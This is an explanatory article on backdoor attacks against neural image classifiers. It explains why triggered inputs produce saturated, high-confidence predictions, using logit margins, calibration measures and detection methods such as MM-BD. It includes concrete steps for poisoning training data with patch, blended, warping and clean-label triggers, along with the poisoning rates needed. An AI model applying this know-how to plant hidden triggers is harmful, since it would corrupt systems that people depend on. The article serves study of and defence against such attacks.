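# Why backdoor triggers produce saturated, overconfident predictions in neural classifiers

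## Backdoor attacks, logits and softmax confidence

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input has a particular pattern or distortion, called the trigger. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes. The attacker wants the classifier to assign images with the trigger to one chosen class, called the target class. The true class of such an image is called its source class.

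When an input contains the trigger, a backdoored network often assigns the target class a probability close to one. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Explaining this confidence requires some background on how an attacker plants a trigger and how a network turns an image into probabilities.

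### Planting a backdoor

The simplest attack works on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Suppose the attacker wants 1s to come out as 5s. In the procedure of Gu and colleagues, the steps are these:

1. The attacker picks some images of a 1 at random from the training set and copies them.
2. In each copy the attacker brightens a single pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in all the original images, so no clean digit carries the trigger by accident.
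3. The attacker labels the copies "5" and adds them to the training set. They are now the poisoned samples.
4. The network trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.
5. At test time the attacker brightens the same pixel in a new image of a 1, and the network answers "5".

Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The least successful attack, which made the network classify 1s as 5s, failed on only 0.09% of the stamped test images. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in an untampered network, so a user who checked the model only on clean images would see nothing wrong.

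Training treats poisoned samples the same way as clean ones. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the objective that training tries to minimise as the sum of the loss over the clean samples and the same loss over the poisoned ones. They define the poisoning rate as ε = m/n, the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the original training set. The rate can be low. In 2017 Gu's group reported success with 10% of the training set poisoned. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted the same kind of backdoor with 75 of the 50,000 training images (0.15%) of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers rates from 0.1% to 10%.

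The usual yardstick is the attack success rate. Turner and colleagues define it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | true class ≠ target class ],

where T stamps the trigger onto a test image x and f is the network's answer. The condition leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since a stamped 5 that comes out as a 5 is no success for the attacker.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered images classified as the target class, normally however narrowly that class wins, while confidence is the probability the network assigns to its prediction on a single image. In the traffic-sign experiment, the network classified 90.3% of the test stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, which is a success rate. The 95% for the photographed sign was the network's confidence on one image. Some studies deliberately combine the two measures. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep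 Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counts a prediction only if its probability exceeds 0.85, because face-recognition systems, its target, often require a minimum probability before accepting a match. A high success rate under that rule implies fairly high confidence, but without such a threshold it implies very little about confidence.

### Four families of trigger

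A patch trigger replaces some pixels outright. With x for the original image, u for the pattern and b for a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write the stamped image, pixel by pixel, as

x′ = (1 − b)·x + b·u.

The bright pixel on the MNIST digits is a patch, and so is the Post-it note.

A blended trigger is a faint overlay, often across the whole picture. Chen and colleagues used

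x′ = α·u + (1 − α)·x,

where the opacity α lies between 0 and 1. Their patterns included a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The attacker may choose a small α for the training images, so that nobody notices the pattern, and a larger α at test time, when secrecy may matter less. The success rate rose with the test-time α, and 115 poisoned samples, in a training collection of several hundred thousand face images, could bring it above 80%.

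Warping bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly, without adding new content. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) define the trigger as x′ = W(x, M), where the warping field M gives the offset from which the function W takes each pixel's colour. To build M, they lay a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 in their experiments), draw a random shift for each grid point, scale the shifts to a chosen strength, interpolate smoothly between the points and clip any shift that would reach past the border. They use the same field for every image.

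Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained with plain poisoning on warped images reached high attack success rates but had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself. They therefore added a second group of training images, warped with randomly perturbed versions of the warping field and left with their true labels, so that only the exact warp predicted the target class. With 10% of the images poisoned and another 20% in this second group, the success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. The method assumes that the attacker runs the training, whereas patch, blended and clean-label attacks can work through the data alone.

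Clean-label poisoning differs from the other families in its labels more than in its trigger. The attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and changes no label. At test time the trigger goes onto images of other classes, as before. The trigger itself can be a patch, an overlay or something else. One overlay comes from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, who added a faint pattern of vertical stripes to traffic signs:

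v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf / w),

where j is the pixel's column, w the width of the image, f the number of waves across it and Δ their strength. (The row i makes no difference.) A recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), sorts the literature along the same line, with "dirty-label" as the name for attacks that relabel.

Leaving the labels alone makes the attacker's job harder. If a stamped 1 is labeled "5", the network has to use the trigger to fit the label, because nothing else separates that image from the clean 1s. But the network can classify a stamped 5 with the label "5" by its shape and ignore the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried stamping correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images without changing them in any other way. They stamped a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, and the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then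 altered the images before stamping them, just enough to make them hard to classify by content while a person would still agree with the label. With this change, 75 images were enough to pass 50% for half of the classes. Barni and colleagues left the images otherwise intact and needed to stamp a larger share of them. On MNIST, their attack weakened rapidly when they stamped less than 20% of the target class. Later attacks need far fewer images. *Narcissus* (2022) needed only 0.05% of the training set, and its attacker sees no training images outside the target class.

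### From features to probabilities

All these attacks end in the same place, the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers, the penultimate features h(x). The last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit:

z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c.

Here w_c is a list of weights for class c, b_c is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This step is linear, so when one feature grows, each logit changes by that increase times a fixed weight, regardless of the other features. Doubling all the features also doubles the gaps between the logits, apart from the contribution of the constants. Any large gap between two logits must therefore come from large features, large differences between the weights, or features that align closely with those differences.

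Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

The softmax outputs are positive and add up to one, and the largest is the network's confidence. They depend only on the differences between logits, since adding 100 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax fraction by the same factor.

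Training compares these probabilities with the labels through the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the label in the training set. For a poisoned sample, y is the target class, whatever the picture shows. The loss is zero only if p_y is exactly one, which softmax never reaches with finite logits. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gaps between the logit for y and the others grow, even after the prediction is correct. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this in small networks trained without regularisation, mostly on modular arithmetic. Once such a network classified all its training examples correctly, the updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any predictions. How far the logits grow depends on the rest of the training setup. In similar experiments, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen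 (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that the gaps levelled off if the optimiser also shrank the weights a little at each step. Both studies used clean networks on toy problems, so they show that ordinary training can push networks toward certainty, but they don't measure how strong that push is for a trigger.

### What a margin is worth in confidence

The logit margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive exactly when that class wins. Take a classifier with ten classes and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the nine losing logits are all equal. If the winner leads by m, dividing the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction by the winner's exponential gives

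p = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−m)).

| Logit margin m | Confidence p | Probability left for the other nine classes | Cross-entropy loss if the winner matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.768 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 | 0.00000002 |

The first five units of margin raise the confidence by 0.84, the next five by less than 0.06, and the five after that by about 0.0004. This flattening is called saturation. The probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that raising the winning logit further barely changes them.

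For a given margin m over the highest rival, the winning class has the lowest confidence when all the losing logits are equal. If one rival's logit is far above the other eight, those eight add little to the softmax sum and p approaches 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.993 at a margin of 5. In all other cases, the confidence lies between the two formulas. At a margin of 10, both formulas give near-certainty.

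Barron and colleagues show that in the standard 32-bit format, computers round the probability to exactly 1 once their version of the margin passes about 16.6. Their version subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, while the table's subtracts only the largest of those logits. With nine equal losing logits, their margin is smaller by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the limit is about 18.8 on the table's scale. In the coarser 16-bit format bf16, the limit on that scale is about 7.7.

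Softmax confidence can hide large differences between triggered images. If one image has a logit margin of 10 and another a margin of 20, their confidences are 0.9996 and 0.99999998, which would look identical on a chart of probabilities. Yet the second margin is twice the first, and since the last layer is linear, the features or the weights must differ substantially between the two cases. Studying what the trigger does inside the network therefore requires looking at the logits.

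*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a clean network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. A score computed from the logits before softmax (again the logarithm of the summed exponentials, this time over all ten classes) was 11.19 for the first image and 7.11 for the second. A clean network can therefore produce near-certain predictions for inputs outside its classes, so near-certainty alone is not proof of a backdoor.

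Near-certainty in the wrong class is harder to explain for a triggered image than for the house number, because the triggered image does belong to one of the network's classes and still contains the evidence for that class. For example, a 1 with one bright pixel added is still a 1 in every other pixel. The attacker also doesn't need near-certainty to succeed. By the formula above, a margin of 1 makes the target class win with a confidence of only 0.23, and that still counts as a success in the attack success rate.

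## What it means to call a triggered prediction overconfident

Calling a backdoored network overconfident can mean three different things:

1. Its confidence on triggered inputs is high.
2. Its confidence on triggered inputs is higher than on clean inputs.
3. Its confidence on triggered inputs is unjustified. Among its predictions with 99% confidence, say, far fewer than 99% are correct.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A network may be 99% confident on triggered images and just as confident on clean ones. It may also be overconfident on triggered images at only 60% confidence, if it is wrong about nearly all of them.

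### Measuring confidence and calibration

The simplest measure of confidence is the maximum softmax probability. Its average over triggered images shows whether confidence is high, and comparing that average with the average over clean images shows whether it is higher than usual. The comparison gets difficult near 1, where softmax saturates.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

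With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. If the top class has a probability of 0.943, the entropy is 0.34 when the other nine classes share the rest equally and 0.22 when one other class has all of it. Entropy adds some information about the runners-up, but it saturates too. Like the maximum probability, it does not depend on which class wins, so a triggered image that the network assigns to its true class with high confidence has low entropy even though the attack failed.

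The logit margin is better than entropy or the maximum probability for comparing triggered with clean inputs, because it does not saturate. But none of the three can show whether confidence is justified, because none depends on whether the prediction is correct.

That takes a measure of calibration. A network is calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To estimate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

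ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, note that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of bins. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.1 may come from too much confidence or too little. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) introduced a score that tells the two apart.

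When measuring a backdoor's overconfidence, the choice of test images matters as much as the formula. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on clean images, and 1% of the test images carry a trigger that makes it predict the wrong class with near-certainty. The ECE over the whole test set is then only about 0.01. The overconfidence is obvious only when the ECE is computed on the triggered images alone.

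### True labels and poisoned labels

Computing an ECE also requires deciding which answers count as correct. In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 1,000 triggered images, none originally from the target class. It assigns 970 to the target class and the other 30 to their true classes.

| Triggered images | Confidence | Accuracy by true labels | Accuracy by attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
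| 970 assigned to the target class | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 left in their true class | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| **ECE over all 1,000** | | **0.97** | **0.03** |

The network is almost as badly calibrated as possible when measured against the true labels, but close to perfectly calibrated when measured against the attacker's labels. Overall accuracy against the attacker's labels is the attack success rate, here 97%. If the attacker also stamped images of the target class, some target-class predictions would be correct by the true labels. With ten equally common classes and a fully successful attack, one in ten would be correct.

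The attacker's labels may seem an odd standard, but they are the ones on which the network trained. There is a simple argument that near-certainty is the right answer by that standard:

1. In the training data, the trigger occurs only with the target label.
2. Among training images with the trigger, the share labelled as the target class is therefore 1, whatever else the images show.
3. Cross-entropy training pulls the predicted probabilities towards such shares.
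4. The network can tell triggered images from clean ones.
5. Triggered test images resemble the poisoned samples.
6. The network should therefore give the target class a probability near 1 on triggered test images.

When the attacker relabels every poisoned sample and no clean image contains the trigger by accident, the share of triggered training images with the target label is 1. A share of 1 seems to make the model more confident. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) found that the average probability of the target class was close to 100% when all poisoned samples had the target label, and usually much lower when only some did.

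The pull towards label shares follows from the loss. Consider a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, a share q of which has the target label. If the network gives the target class probability p on all of them, and there is only one other class, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. For q = 0.6, training gains nothing by going past 0.6. For q = 1, the loss falls all the way to p = 1.

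Real networks can memorise single images, so they need not behave like this. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 images into "animal" and "object", relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a network until it fit every training label. The network then classified roughly 30% of unseen cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although the labels had never distinguished cats from other animals. If a trigger behaves like the cats, with a share of 100% instead of 30%, nearly all triggered images should be classified as the target class. But Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the predicted class, so their result supports a high success rate more directly than high confidence.

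Carrell and colleagues found that in clean networks of several architectures, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set was close to zero, even early in training when many predictions were still wrong. This fits the argument, but ECE could be low over a whole poisoned training set even if the calibration error were large on the few images that carry a trigger.

Whether the network can tell triggered images from clean ones depends on the trigger. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, model the training data as a mixture, in which a share ρ of the images has the trigger and the target label and the rest are clean. Let b(x) and c(x) be the densities of triggered and clean images at x, and q(x) the probability that a clean image at x belongs to the target class. Bayes' rule then gives

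P(target | x) = [ρ·b(x) + (1 − ρ)·c(x)·q(x)] / [ρ·b(x) + (1 − ρ)·c(x)].

If clean images never look like x, then c(x) = 0 and the probability is exactly 1, however few images the attacker poisoned. MNIST digits with a bright corner pixel meet this condition. If clean images can occur at x, the probability depends heavily on the poisoning rate. With ρ = 1% and q(x) = 0, triggered images must be about 9,800 times as dense as clean ones at x for the probability to reach 0.99.

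A faint trigger may therefore work less reliably. When Wang, Kundu and colleagues raised the pixel value of a square patch on CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, the success rate rose from 0.87 to 0.99. They also prove an upper bound on a poisoned network's error on triggered inputs, for two classes and a fixed trigger. The bound combines a term for the overlap between triggered and clean images with a second term, the network's average error on the whole mixture divided by ρ. With ρ = 1%, an average error of 0.002 still allows an error of 0.2 on triggered inputs, even with no overlap, so a low average error does not guarantee the right probability on so small a share of the data.

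### Combinations missing from training

The argument fails when triggered test images do not resemble the poisoned samples. After clean-label poisoning, for example, a triggered image of another class has no counterpart in the training data. Both densities in the formula above are then zero, so the fraction is 0/0 and the training data do not determine a probability for the image.

If the attacker stamped only 5s, the network may classify a stamped 1 as a 5 based on the trigger or as a 1 based on its shape. Both rules fit the training labels equally well. We can't use the poisoned labels to judge whether either prediction is calibrated, because the training set contains no stamped 1s. If the network predicts the target class with near-certainty, the explanation has to come from how it generalises.

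Attacks that relabel the poisoned images can leave the same gap in the training data. If the attacker poisons images from only one source class, the training data contain no examples of the trigger on other classes. Using a stronger overlay at test time than in training also produces images unlike any in the training data.

### How confident clean predictions are

Whether triggered inputs get higher confidence than clean ones depends on the network's confidence on clean inputs, which is often already high. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that networks of the time, such as ResNet, were systematically overconfident on clean test images. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported underconfidence in some newer models, and *Two Sides of Miscalibration* found it in many, including vision transformers.

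*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three established architectures with three newer ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ones were consistently underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On corrupted images or harder photographs, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, but much less in the newer models.

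They tested no triggered images, so it remains open whether an underconfident network is also less confident on them. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for poor calibration, would not help. It divides all logits by one constant, fitted on held-out images. This never changes which class scores highest, so it can make a wrong answer less confident but cannot correct it. For an underconfident network, the constant is below 1, which would make the wrong answer more confident.

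Peng et al. and Wang, Kundu et al. ran their image-classification attacks on convolutional networks, including ResNets, so the older findings on overconfidence apply more closely to their experiments. High confidence is normal on training images, so near-certainty on a poisoned training sample is not remarkable in itself. Carrell et al. trained a small vision transformer on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks, and by the end both its error and its ECE on those images were approaching zero. When error approaches zero, ECE can do the same only if average confidence approaches 1. On unseen images, the network's confidence was also close to 1, but its ECE had risen almost to its error rate.

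Triggered inputs do not always get higher confidence than clean ones, at least outside image classification. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examined a backdoored language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the model's final layers, the maximum probability was significantly higher for clean reviews than for reviews with the trigger.

### Poisoned samples against clean ones

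Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison for image classifiers in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks*. They compared a network's confidence on poisoned samples with its confidence on clean training images of the target class. They tested six attacks: BadNets and TrojanNN, which use square patches; the clean-label attack of Turner's group; the attack of Barni's group, which uses stripes; Refool, which uses reflections; and FTrojan, which hides the trigger in the image's frequencies. Before making the comparison for each attack, they raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points until the success rate passed 95%.

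In all six attacks, most poisoned samples had higher confidence than the clean ones. The same was true of three variants: one that poisoned a single source class, one that used several triggers for one target class, and one that used several triggers for several target classes. A separate experiment varied the poisoning rate of BadNets. When the attack success rate was 85%, the average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned samples and 0.92 on clean ones.

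This is good evidence that poisoned samples get more confidence than clean ones, but the difference in the BadNets example is small. If every sample had the average confidence and the losing logits were equal, the margin would be about 5.1 for poisoned samples (0.95) and 4.6 for clean ones (0.92). The real margins surely vary, and averages of saturated probabilities could hide a larger difference. The samples also come from the training set, so the figures do not measure the network's confidence on new triggered images. Judged against the poisoned labels, an average of 0.95 is not overconfident, because every one of these samples has the target label and full calibration would require a confidence of 1.

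Wang, Yao and colleagues remark that the raw distributions of clean and poisoned samples are hard to tell apart, especially when the trigger changes the image only slightly. They tried a simple detector that compared the average penultimate-layer features of the most and least confident training images in each class. It missed the stripe attack and raised false alarms on two of the four clean networks, so even a clean network can have a high-confidence group whose features look unusual. Their proposed detector worked better, but it does not rely on confidence alone. It learns a patch that changes the predictions on high-confidence images and checks whether the patch also works on low-confidence ones.

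*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) ranks training images by their cross-entropy loss against their given labels. It calls this loss "entropy", but it is not the entropy defined above. Low-ranked images are those whose labels the network gives a higher probability than it does for most other images. Poisoned samples from classical attacks clustered at the low end. The losses of poisoned samples from clean-label attacks overlapped substantially with those of clean images, though the two groups still tended to differ in the backdoored network. The extra confidence therefore seems clearest where the attacker changes the labels, as the argument from label shares would predict.

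### What the risk bound proves

Wang, Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their observation that an effective attack needs high confidence on poisoned samples. Let g be the classifier with the lowest expected loss on clean data and g_a the one with the lowest expected loss on poisoned data. R is the expected loss on clean data with true labels, a_z the share of class z that the attacker poisons, D_z the set of those images, and t the target class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

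R(g_a) − R(g) ≤ 4·Rad + 2M·√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + 2·Σ_z a_z Σ_{i in D_z} |ℓ(g(x_i), z) − ℓ(g_a(x_i), t)|.

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, M is an upper limit on that loss, and n is the number of training images. Rad, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily this type of classifier can fit random labels. The last term compares the loss on each poisoned image before and after poisoning. The researchers conclude that a highly successful attack is unlikely if these losses are close and there are few poisoned images.

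That conclusion does not follow. One reason is that the left side of the inequality measures how much worse the backdoored classifier does on clean data, not how often the attack succeeds. A good backdoor barely changes clean performance, so the left side can be near zero while the attack succeeds almost every time. In the paper's own BadNets experiment, clean accuracy fell only from 85.85% to 85.05%, while the attack success rate reached 96.34%.

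The bound also does not imply high confidence rather than low. Because of the absolute value, the last term grows whether the loss on poisoned samples is much lower or much higher than before. And since this is an upper bound, the left side can be small even when the right side is large.

The proof in the 2022 preprint *Confidence Matters* also assumes that the trigger is small enough to ignore. But without the trigger, poisoned and clean images of class z come from the same distribution, so the classifier cannot tell which ones to assign to the target class. If 3% of the class has the target label, the best prediction for any image in it is a 3% chance of the target class. The assumption therefore reduces poisoning to ordinary label noise and removes the trigger, the feature that makes near-certainty reasonable. The bound also needs a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks unless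 something keeps the probabilities away from zero. The support for the observation therefore comes from the measurements.

### The selection effect

Those measurements are also biased, because researchers mostly study attacks that succeeded. Wang, Yao and colleagues limited their main comparison to attacks that met a 95% success threshold. In the preprint, BadNets on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 77.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% (50 images) and 96.3% at 3% (1,500 images), so the threshold excludes the weaker setting. Their experiment with varying poisoning rates is less affected by this bias, and it found that confidence on poisoned samples rose above the clean baseline as the success rate increased. Comparing only strong attacks therefore makes the difference in confidence look more universal than it is.

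A trigger succeeds on a single image if the target class wins by any margin. A high success rate across a test set requires a larger typical margin, because some images are harder to override than others. Suppose the target class's margins over triggered images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 (again an invented number). For 95% of the margins to be positive, their mean must be about 4.9, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.94 if the losing logits are equal. For 99%, the mean must be about 7, and the confidence is 0.99. Selecting for a high success rate can therefore produce high typical confidence without any special property of triggers, although a narrower spread would require a smaller mean margin.

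Some definitions of a successful attack require more than misclassification into the target class. Wang, Kundu and colleagues call an attack successful only if the error in the poisoned network's probabilities is of the same order as a clean network's error on clean inputs. This must hold for both clean and triggered inputs, and for triggered inputs they measure the error from a target-class probability of 1. An attack that makes the target class only slightly more probable than the others therefore does not count as a success.

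## Why a trigger needs a large logit margin to override an image's true class

A backdoored network has to give different answers for two almost identical images, such as "1" for a clean 1 and "5" for the same 1 with one bright pixel. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, whose MM-BD method detects backdoors in trained networks, use a linear model to calculate how far the trigger must move the logits to change the answer.

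### The 2τ argument

In their model, each logit is a linear function of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c · x. They assume that after training, every sample has a logit margin of at least τ > 0 for its label. Let x be an image from source class s, and let v be a trigger that the attacker adds to x before relabelling the result as target class t.

1. The poisoned sample x + v has the label t, so its target logit exceeds its source logit by at least τ: (w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ.
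2. The clean image x has the label s, so its source logit exceeds its target logit by at least τ: (w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ.
3. Adding the two inequalities removes x: (w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger must therefore add at least 2τ to the difference between the target and source logits, one τ to cancel the source class's lead and another to put the target class ahead by τ. For example, if τ = 4, the "1" logit for a clean image of a 1 might exceed the "5" logit by 4. The trigger must then add 8 to the difference for "5" to lead by 4.

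The trigger itself contributes at least 2τ to the margin. For the triggered image as a whole, step 1 guarantees a margin of only τ, the same as for any clean training image. So the argument alone gives no reason to expect more confidence on triggered images than on clean ones.

### What the argument assumes

In any network, linear or not, if the target class's logit trails the source class's by at least τ without the trigger and leads by at least τ with it, the trigger has changed the difference between them by at least 2τ. In a linear model this change is the same for every image, while in a deep network it can vary.

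The last layer of a deep network is still linear, and Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, apply the argument there. They write the penultimate features of a triggered image as the clean features h(x) plus a shift δ. The target class then beats class j by at least Δ if

(w_t − w_j)·h(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

The first term is the evidence in the original image, which is normally negative when j is the source class. The second is the trigger's contribution, and the third is the difference between the constants. Yu and colleagues count the constants as part of the backdoor's effect, and in one of their networks, a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had the largest constant. But a larger constant also raises the target logit on clean images, so it cancels when the clean and triggered conditions are combined, and δ still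 has to supply the full 2τ.

The derivation also assumes an additive trigger. A patch replaces pixels, so its effect depends on what it covers. If the covered pixels contained evidence for the source class, removing them reduces that class's lead. A blended trigger with opacity α dims the original image to 1 − α of its strength, which in the linear model shrinks the source class's lead by the same factor. The overlay then needs to contribute only (2 − α)τ, or 1.8τ at an opacity of 0.2, although the total change is still at least 2τ.

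The 2τ bound applies only when the clean image favours another class by τ, so it requires the poisoned images to be relabelled. In a clean-label attack, the image's own content may already supply the margin of τ, and the trigger need not contribute anything.

The remaining premise is that the network fits both versions of the image with margin τ. In the threat model of Wang, Xiang and colleagues, the attacker collects source images independently, so the clean version of a poisoned sample may not be in the training set. In that case, Step 2 relies on the network generalising to that image. If the network misclassifies the clean image or barely gets it right, a smaller contribution from the trigger is enough. A weaker claim holds without assuming τ, namely that to flip a correctly classified image to the target class, the trigger must contribute more than the source class's lead over the target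 on that image.

The trigger must also be able to contribute this much without spoiling clean predictions. On MNIST the corner pixel is dark in every clean digit, so training can give it any weight without changing the clean logits. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalise this to linear classifiers with additive triggers. They define a memorisation capacity, roughly the number of extra groups of unusual inputs that the classifiers could label arbitrarily while staying correct on clean data. If the clean data occupy only k of d dimensions and the true classifier separates them with a margin, the capacity is at least d − k. The capacity is zero in another of their examples, where the data fill a convex region. Images are closer to the first case, since many pixel patterns never occur in photographs.

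### Why the margin overshoots

A fixed trigger has to work on many images, including the hardest, which the 2τ argument doesn't account for. As a hypothetical example, suppose clean source images have margins between 4 and 12, the target class is always the runner-up, and τ is 4. For the image with margin 12, the trigger must contribute 12 to tie and 4 more to win by τ, or 16 in total. In a linear model, it contributes the same 16 to every other image.

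| Source class's margin without the trigger | Trigger's contribution | Target class's margin with the trigger | Confidence with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 0.99994 |

The confidences assume ten classes, with equal logits for the nine losing classes. The image that is hardest to override ends at the minimum margin, and all the others end above it. The excess is largest for the images whose true class the classifier was least certain about.

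This explains high confidence on triggered images, but not necessarily higher confidence than on clean ones. In the table, the average margin is 8 both before and after, because the trigger only reverses the order of the margins. Whether the trigger raises the average depends on how the clean margins are distributed. If nine images have a clean margin of 4 and one has 12, adding the trigger raises the average from 4.8 to 11.2. If nine have 12 and one has 4, the average falls from 11.2 to 4.8. Overshoot therefore makes the average margin larger on triggered images than on clean ones when a few hard images need a much stronger trigger than the many easy ones.

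More poisoned samples should increase the overshoot, because a larger group is likely to include a harder image. If source margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, the hardest of 10 images has a margin of about 11 on average, and the hardest of 100 about 13. The trigger would have to contribute about 15 in the first case and 17 in the second. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured higher confidence on poisoned samples at higher poisoning rates, which fits this prediction. But extra poisoned samples also give the trigger more weight in the training loss, which could produce the same trend.

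Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training does little to discourage overshooting. A deep network could in principle avoid it by adding 16 on hard images and only 8 on easy ones.

### The largest margin on any input

MM-BD's user has only the trained network and does not know the trigger, so the method cannot measure margins on triggered images. Instead, for each class, it starts from 30 images of random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to make that class's logit margin as large as possible. The largest result is the class's maximum margin. The method then sets aside the highest of these maxima, fits a probability distribution to the rest, and raises an alarm if a maximum at least as high as the one set aside would have a probability below 5% under that distribution.

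The maximum is an upper bound on the target class's margin for triggered images, but real triggered images may all lie far below it because the optimised inputs need not look like photographs. In the linear model, a stamped source image is guaranteed a margin of only τ, because its content is still evidence for the source class. If the attacker poisoned images from every other class, a stamped image of the target class has a margin of at least 3τ, with τ from its content and 2τ from the trigger. An optimised input can also combine both kinds of evidence.

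Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least 2τ, compared with at least τ for legitimate samples. Because both figures are minimums, they do not establish which class has the larger maximum. A class with very distinctive features could reach 10τ without any trigger. The derivation also compares the target class only with the source classes, so if the attacker poisoned just one source class, it does not cover the gap between the target and a third class. Experiments are needed to determine whether the target class has an unusually large maximum margin.

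Their simplest test used points in a plane. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes from a mixture of many Gaussian clusters, to imitate the variety within natural classes, and added 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3. In both cases, a network with three hidden layers reached nearly 91% accuracy on clean test points. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. Margin maps of the plane showed an abnormally high peak for class 3 in both networks, and the peak stood out more with 100 poisoned points.

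Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared the logits of two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a single-pixel trigger whose target was "deer". In each network, they searched for the input with the highest deer logit. The backdoor boosted this logit, and the logits of the other classes were significantly lower than in the clean network, although the search had not tried to lower them. They attribute the boost to abnormally large activations, which a companion defence caps. On a poisoned sample, the cross-entropy gradient raises the target logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's predicted probability, so the source class is pushed down most while it still dominates the prediction.

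Suppression of other logits matters for detection because a high logit alone does not imply a large margin. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, maximising the logit for "plunger" produced a similarly high logit for "drumstick".

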